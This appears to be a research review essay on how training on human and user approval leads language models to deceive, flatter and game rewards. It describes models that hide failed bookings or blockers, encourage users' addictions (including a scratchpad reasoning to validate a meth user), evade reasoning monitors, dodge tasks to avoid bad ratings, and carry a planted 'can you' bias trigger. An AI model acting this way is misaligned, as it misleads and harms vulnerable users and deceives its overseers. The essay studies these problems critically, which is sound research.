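The rerun by Chandna and colleagues shows that accuracy can improve a lot under a proxy reward, but it didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would find the retrained model's remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose evaluators approve 45% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, roughly as in the original study. As accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers they approved would fall from about 23 in every hundred answers to about 20. Each error would be more likely to get past an evaluator, but there would be fewer errors, so slightly fewer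 people would be misled.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. They expect the other question setting to have the same flaws, since its reward model was also trained and run without the stories. They found milder flaws in the programming setting, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

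### The reply

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They say they chose the flaws in the reward models on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so the researchers withheld the article from the reward model. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by the word "unintended" because they never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, though they grant that intention is a matter of degree.

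The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. It is realistic for a judge to know less than the model, but a judge's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer questions about it. The judge also had less to go on than anyone in the study, where people had the passage and could look up quotations. Earlier research on AI debate, which the reply cites as a precedent, also kept judges from reading the full story, but it gave them help, such as a tool that marked which quotations came from the text.

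Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither choice. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the inputs for each stage of training, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the opening, so few readers would have worked out from it what either model received.

### What is left of the claim

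Evaluators under time pressure did approve many more of the trained models' errors, and the critique gives no reason to doubt that. For the questions, though, the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF causes this. It shows only that training makes a model more persuasive when the model can't find the truth and the reward can't detect it, which is still worrying.

The programming result is more convincing because its reward resembles how people check code in practice. Any developer who accepts programs after a couple of simple tests has set up something similar. But the result rests on ten evaluators, a borderline p-value and a small model from 2023. Researchers should rerun the experiment with full problem descriptions and a human study, and readers shouldn't assume the effect is the same size in current systems.

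Competent developers can easily avoid cutting the stories short, but they will find it harder to avoid tasks that are beyond both the model and its grader. A model that can't solve a research problem, and whose grader can't check the solution, is in much the same position as one that has to discuss a story it hasn't read. A convincing attempt may earn much more reward than an honest one. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is plausible for future models, and the theory of partial observation supports the same concern without relying on the disputed experiment.

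Human judgements may be less reliable than either side of this dispute assumes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that annotators and AI judges often fail to notice when someone swaps their stated preference for the opposite one. The usual measures of a reward model's quality didn't reveal the corrupted data either. These findings concern the ratings and don't show how far training would exploit the weakness.

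### Obstacles that models leave out

A recent finding looks a lot like the hidden error message. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, in a section headed "Blocker Deception", that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

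OpenAI's finding doesn't establish why the models leave out bad news. Graders who saw only tidy final reports may have taught them to do it. But training for brevity could also make a model drop a detail that the user needed, and so could a mistaken belief that it had worked around the problem. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, but this doesn't explain why they so often don't by default.

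Other signs of deception in recent models don't settle the question either. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI dropped that model because it didn't meet safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the model's reports harder to trust, but a model could acquire these habits in many ways besides training on human approval.

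To separate the explanations, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's graders would read the full record of its work, and the second's would read only its final report. If the second copy's reports left out more obstacles, the difference would come from what the graders could see.

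## What happens when a model is trained on its users' thumbs-up?

People who ask a chatbot for advice reveal a lot about themselves, often including the answer they hope for. If they then rate the reply, training can reward the model for tailoring its answers to each user. Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can't tailor its answers to them in this way. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model before rating it, because their messages reveal information about them.

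Users also tend to rate an answer by how it makes them feel at the time. Someone trying to stop drinking may give a thumbs-up to a message saying that one more night won't matter, and nobody asks them to rate it again the next morning. And a few users may reward harmful answers on purpose to make the model produce more of them.

### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues tested what this kind of feedback does to a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and trained it over many rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by a second language model that also scored its replies from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote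 about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, room or table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking worked, to cast doubt on the plan, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
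| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, and rates later replies higher after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model mostly behaved well, and the algorithm could find new behaviour only by sampling the model's own replies. Harmful behaviour still took hold within a few rounds and then got worse. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

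Only the advice setting clearly rewards the model for changing the person. The first reply makes the user more likely to act, and if the user acts, the next reply scores higher. In the other three settings, the model mostly exploits wishes and blind spots users already have, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried optimising over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm was no greater than with one or two. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about slow influence over weeks or months.

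Repeating the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also increased harmful behaviour substantially. So the result isn't limited to one small Llama model, although all of these models are old and weak by 2026 standards.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people would give a low rating to a therapist who encouraged their relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated therapy users into two groups. *Gameable* users gave high scores to harmful validation, and the rest gave them to honest help. Each opening message came with a user profile like one a chatbot might keep in memory, and the profiles of gameable users included hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

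When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Some invented scores show why being rare didn't protect them. Suppose gameable users give 9 to validation and 4 to honest advice, while other users give 2 and 8. If the model can't tell the groups apart, validating everyone pays only when the gameable share $q$ satisfies

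$$5q > 6(1-q), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \tfrac{6}{11} \approx 55\%.$$

At 2%, it would lower the average score by almost 6 points. But if the profile reveals which group a user is in, the model can treat each group separately, gaining 5 points on every gameable user and losing nothing on the others. This holds whether gameable users make up half the population or one in a thousand. If the share is smaller, training has fewer examples to learn from, but the direction of the incentive doesn't change.

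The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the hint. With 2% gameable users, validating someone because of a hint pays only if

$$\frac{P(\text{hint} \mid \text{gameable})}{P(\text{hint} \mid \text{other})} > \frac{6}{5} \times \frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 59.$$

The hint must be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The experiment's profiles could well meet that standard, because the researchers had them written to tell the two groups apart.

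Williams and colleagues found that the model could learn to treat gameable users differently even when nothing described them as gullible. It learned even faster when the only difference was that gameable users liked red instead of blue. They suggest that mentioning gullibility had made a safety-trained model more careful. When they removed the profile and left only faint hints in the message, the model struggled to tell users apart in one exchange but managed it in two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to distinguish users during the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

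However, half of the users in these extra tests were gameable. At that proportion, with any scores similar to the ones I invented, a hint would be worth acting on even if it were only slightly more common among gameable users than among the rest. The researchers didn't test faint hints with a tiny minority of vulnerable users, which is probably closer to what a real chatbot faces.

### How the model justified itself

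To see how a trained model would explain its behaviour, the researchers gave it a private scratchpad to write in before replying. They used a version trained with 10% gameable users and showed it pairs of users who differed only in their character traits. In one pair, both users were restaurant owners, three days off methamphetamine, who asked whether a small amount would get them through the week.

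When a user's profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and that the drug he was addicted to was the only way for him to keep his job. It then told him to take some and called him an amazing taxi driver. When the profile described him as willing to look at how his addiction affected his family, the same model suggested exercise or meditation.

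In the scratchpads, the model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues had not used a scratchpad during training, so the distortion must have spread from the replies to the reasoning. They speculate that the model had absorbed the excuses it was giving to users. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found that models trained to write out their reasoning also increasingly rationalised whatever behaviour training had rewarded, even on topics unrelated to safety.

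The line about keeping him coming back may not be the model's real reason for its reply. The instructions told the model to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation, which encourages it to come up with one. The researchers don't claim to know whether the scratchpad shows what produced the reply.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tested the fix a developer would probably try first, adding safety training, by mixing two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

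The researchers had more success with filtering. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. One version used a plain instruction to look for harm, another used a longer list of principles, and a third used a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. A fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

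In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed too much. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the plan never discovers that the tool failed. The judge had the tool's error messages, and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

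In the therapy and politics settings, the judge worked fairly well, letting through conversations that were much less harmful than the model's usual output. But the model trained on them still learned to behave harmfully. If a user prefers the more indulgent of two borderline replies, training on that preference makes the model more indulgent, so the next round's borderline replies are more indulgent to begin with. Discarding the worst conversations doesn't counteract this drift.

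Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively. The scores often barely changed, and for the model trained with 2% gameable users they didn't change at all. Adding safety data improved some scores but didn't stop the harmful therapy replies. The harmful behavior also spread beyond the training topics, as a model trained only in the advice setting lied consistently about bookings.

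These tests don't contain the hints that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could look for it more directly by comparing replies to the same message under different user profiles, as the researchers did with the restaurant owner. But an outside tester would have to guess which differences matter, and few would think to vary the user's favourite colour.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

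Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and decided how those users would respond, so it isn't surprising that a model learned to please them. The researchers admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably lead to better ratings.

They reply that a study with real users would require deploying a new model in every round and training it to exploit people's addictions. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which real people approved more of a trained model's errors. That support is weaker than it looked in 2024, because the question-answering half of that work is disputed. Judging a program under time pressure is also quite different from asking for help with gambling.

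Their better argument is that the result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful replies, and it seems very likely that such users exist. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also quote mental health professionals who thought the company might be understating the risk, since perhaps 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Neither figure measures how many users are gameable as Williams and colleagues define the term, because a person in crisis may well dislike a reply that worsens the crisis, and a healthy person may enjoy flattery.

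The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and exploit such users if it receives their ratings and something distinguishes them from other users. It can't show how often this happens in a product, where other reward signals favor different behavior and most people never rate anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Complaints started at once. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

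Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Citing a user known as Pliny, Goldman (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the old prompt told the model to match the user's vibe and tone, and the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

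The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The finished model also did well on offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to trust the offline and A/B results.

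Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe that decision in more detail in the *New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The winning version, known internally as HH, beat several other candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. HH was therefore selected for user approval as well as trained for it. The daily return rate also favoured HH, so measuring more than the response to a single answer would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

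OpenAI can say with confidence what it added, what its tests showed and which test was missing, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In what it called an early assessment, the company wrote that it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first post, a few days earlier, had put more of the blame on short-term feedback alone.

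According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the internal investigation was more definite, and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That fits the theory of how optimisation amplifies a taste for agreement. But neither post describes training the same model again without the thumbs-up signal, which would be the obvious check. The old system prompt may have contributed too. OpenAI said changing it removed much of the harm, though a prompt can suppress a habit that came from training. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned in Goldman's article that telling a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid *obvious* sycophancy.

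OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try models early. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

The restored version wasn't free of sycophancy either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update that the company had just restored. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases don't show how much of the chatbot's behaviour came from user ratings.

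### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published something closer to the missing experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight of this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

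| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Training on real users' approval produces more approval, and a larger weight produces more of it. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. But helpfulness, as scored by the reward model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The safety scores fell too. Han and colleagues noticed that the heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Filtering out the data responsible made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

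Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that put more weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This looks more like an error in the reward model than manipulation, since there is no reason to think that people like being dismissed.

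The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people also reveal a lot and may want comfort more than accuracy. The experiment measured how often people left hearts, which doesn't show whether they were better off or whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Real users left hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase was from roughly 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The simulated users in the earlier experiment scored every reply, which gave the algorithm far more to learn from.

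### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less validating default model, and some users complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and shared a link to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described a "code red" that put improving ChatGPT ahead of side projects. Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s version also reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to "local user preference optimization", which used comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day.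 Versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, user approval had already shaped the model before the thumbs-up reward was added in April 2025.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a more hopeful case, because programmers can check much of what they are rating. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' responses made the model's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. They also caught two cases of reward hacking. The training process initially discarded examples containing invalid tool requests, so the model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail.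 Later it learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward.

Both tricks resemble the way the booking assistant talked people out of travelling. In each case, the model avoided a bad rating by avoiding the task that would have earned it one. An average satisfaction score can hide this because it covers only the work the model attempted. Cursor noticed the needless questions because it also tracked how often the model edited code, and that rate was falling sharply.

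Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when a model is trained on real users rather than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will complain, which turns each exploit into a bug report. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but much less so for the restaurant owner, who might thank the chatbot for its bad advice. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which could make the model more useful but would let training fit it more closely to the habits of the people who rate it.

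## Do people's beliefs and ratings change after talking to an agreeable model?

A model can gain from slowly changing its raters only if it can change them and they then give higher ratings. In the simulations described earlier, researchers had programmed the users to meet both conditions. Randomised experiments with real people now give fairly good evidence that a chatbot can change opinions. The evidence that this raises later ratings is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

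### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

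After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were one and a half to three times as large when people only imagined the dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

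Participants in the live chats also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

These effects are hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from agreement making them more stubborn. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. That could also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues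 found no difference.

### Opinions and certainty

Political opinions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can measure them before and after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. A third group's chatbot had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

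Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation from agreeable chatbots. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for the enjoyment. This matters for training on approval because training on enjoyment would directly reward warm validation, but would make people more extreme only if one-sided facts came with it.

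A model can also make people overconfident without being told to flatter them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used a default GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their hypotheses, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations). The paper attributes this to biased selection of evidence, since even a perfectly rational person will grow more confident in a guess if a chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit it.

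### Training a model to change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, comes closest to training a model on its effects on real people. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position, so these weren't agreeable chatbots. In the first of three experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained a month later.

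They then trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's belief. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With open-source Llama models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. For the smaller Llama, the shift rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024.

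The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points, although nobody had asked for inaccuracy. Lying doesn't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model made was a better predictor, at about 0.3 points of persuasion per claim. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so it must have favored something else as well.

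Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is reassuring about political persuasion, but it doesn't contradict the simulations in which a model learned to flatter only vulnerable users, because the users in those simulations differed in what they rewarded, while here the model had the same goal with everyone.

By 2026, AI could be more persuasive than even professionals in text-based dialogue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

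So training a chatbot on real people's reactions can make it better at changing their beliefs. But Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded belief change itself. Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards belief change only if people whose beliefs have changed give more thumbs-ups.

### More flattery does not always earn more approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people did not rate an extremely sycophantic chatbot higher than one with no added instructions. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, or gave it no added instructions. In one study, 200 Americans discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written.

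| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Discussions that left people less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.76 | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 4.41 | 3.6% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from default | 9.7% |

The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The default model was already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. Making it more agreeable produced no measurable gain, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small one.

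People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions with each version of the chatbot, and the quality of their finished emails didn't differ either. But they rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

People may also dislike flattery when they see it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Chatbots that seemed to flatter excessively or try too hard to please tended to get worse ratings on other qualities. Those that seemed excited about the conversation tended to get better ratings, and the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. If users judge their own conversations similarly, training on their ratings would discourage obvious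 fawning but might leave a cheerful tone and much uncritical agreement.

Flattery is harder to notice when it is about you. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says users know that models flatter people (Stanford University, 2026) but believes the flattery affects them anyway (Fortune, 2026). The experiments support the narrower claim that telling people a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. Nobody warned them that the reply was flattering, and such a warning might have worked better.

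### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

People gave all of these ratings soon after they first used the chatbot. Researchers have to follow the same people for longer to find out whether using it makes them easier to please.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions friendlier and others more distant by adjusting the model's internal activity. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in a relationship with the user. This kind of friendliness overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same thing.

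At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had slowly fallen while ratings of the distant ones had risen. People never rated the friendly versions as significantly more helpful.

In the earlier ten-conversation example, an assistant accepted a low first score because doing so raised all the later ones. Here, friendliness raised ratings most at the start, so training on ratings from the whole month would still favour it, but for its immediate appeal and not because it made people rate more generously. People also liked moderately friendly versions best and the friendliest ones less.

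People's attachment changed differently. They became sadder each week about their conversations ending. This sadness grew slightly faster with the friendly versions, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Friendly versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would follow this pattern.

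Whether influencing users is rewarded may therefore depend on what the developer measures. A developer training on ratings after each conversation would have seen the advantage of friendliness shrink, but it might have grown for one selecting for daily return, a measure that helped OpenAI choose its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The growth is a guess, because participants followed a fixed schedule and Kirk and colleagues measured their intentions, not how often they came back by choice.

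### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial of sycophancy itself. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. No other reaction to the conversations, including helpfulness and mood, increased over time. If a company trained a model on answers to "Did you feel understood?", this trial would give it some reason to worry about a feedback loop, but the other measures show little sign of one.

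Ibrahim and colleagues also found small effects outside the conversations. The sycophantic group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have built up week by week. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Unlike Rathje and colleagues, the researchers found no significant tendency for people to rate themselves further above average.

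In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to give useful advice as their reason. Many said the sycophantic version understood them best. A thumbs-up given for that reason is sincere, but a developer can learn little from it about whether the advice was good.

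### Has anyone seen the loop close?

No study has yet shown that training a model on real people's ratings changed those people in a way that raised their later ratings. Cheng and colleagues warn of a feedback loop between users' preferences and training, but they infer it from their results and did not observe it.

| Study | What it measured | Where the model's behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
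| Cheng and colleagues | Judgements, ratings, intention to return | The researchers set it up to endorse or criticise |
| Rathje and colleagues | Beliefs, certainty, enjoyment, choice of chatbot | Instructions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Beliefs, some of them again after a month | Instructions, plus training on belief change in some groups |
| Naveed and Fain | Opinions, ratings, writing quality | Instructions, or none |
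| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings, attachment, demand for companionship | Changes to the model's internal activity |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ratings, advice-seeking, choice of chatbot | Instructions |

None of these studies trained a model on approval for the experiment. The commercial models they started from had probably received some such training, but nobody compared them with copies that hadn't received it. Meta's experiment with hearts trained a model on real users' approval and got more approval, but didn't test whether the users had changed.

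The studies also did not measure people's standards for judging AI answers. In both long trials, each person used only one version of the chatbot, so a falling score could mean that the chatbot had become boring or that the person had become harder to please. A rising score would be just as ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest with an experiment on 592 people, but it measured what people expect from each other. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

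Researchers could look for the whole loop by adding retraining to the before-and-after test of users' standards suggested earlier. Two groups would start with the same assistant, but only one group's copy would learn from its users' ratings. Newcomers would then rate the retrained assistant. If its regular users scored it higher than newcomers did, and their standards had shifted towards its habits, some of its success would come from having changed those standards. A low-stakes preference, such as a taste for longer recipes, would be enough for the experiment.

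## Can a model influence the preference data or the reward code instead of the person?

A model can affect its own reward without changing the standards of the people who rate its work. In RLHF, people usually compare answers that the model wrote, so its tendencies determine which answers they can choose from. A coding agent may be able to edit the files that calculate its score.

### Good answers that carry a bias

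Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, study how a model can influence the preference data. Suppose a model's good answers all praise a certain brand of car and its bad answers don't. An annotator with no interest in cars will pick the answers that praise the brand because they are better. The data record which answer the annotator picked but not why, so nothing in the reward model's training data shows that the brand was irrelevant.

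A simple reward model shows the problem. Let it score an answer as

$$r = w_q\,q + w_b\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and $b$ is 1 if the answer praises the brand and 0 if it doesn't. If every comparison sets a good answer with the brand against a bad answer without it, the gap between their scores is always $w_q + w_b$. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this gap, so it is the same for a reward model that cares only about quality ($w_q = 2$, $w_b = 0$) and one that cares only about the brand ($w_q = 0$, $w_b = 2$). Gradient descent starting from zero would give the two equal weight.

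Hahm and colleagues deliberately built such a link into Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on accurate, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" and on bad answers that urged the user to do something harmful. Afterwards, it gave "AI" answers to 42% of prompts containing the phrase "can you" and 12% of other prompts. "Can you" stands in for a hidden trigger that an attacker might plant.

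The researchers then ran an ordinary training pipeline. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human annotators. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair. Only the best answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. A preference for the word itself doesn't explain this gap, since GPT-4.1 usually ranked the answer without it higher when the content was otherwise similar. The pattern was much the same when twenty people judged 1,000 sets of answers, at 36% and 1.3%.

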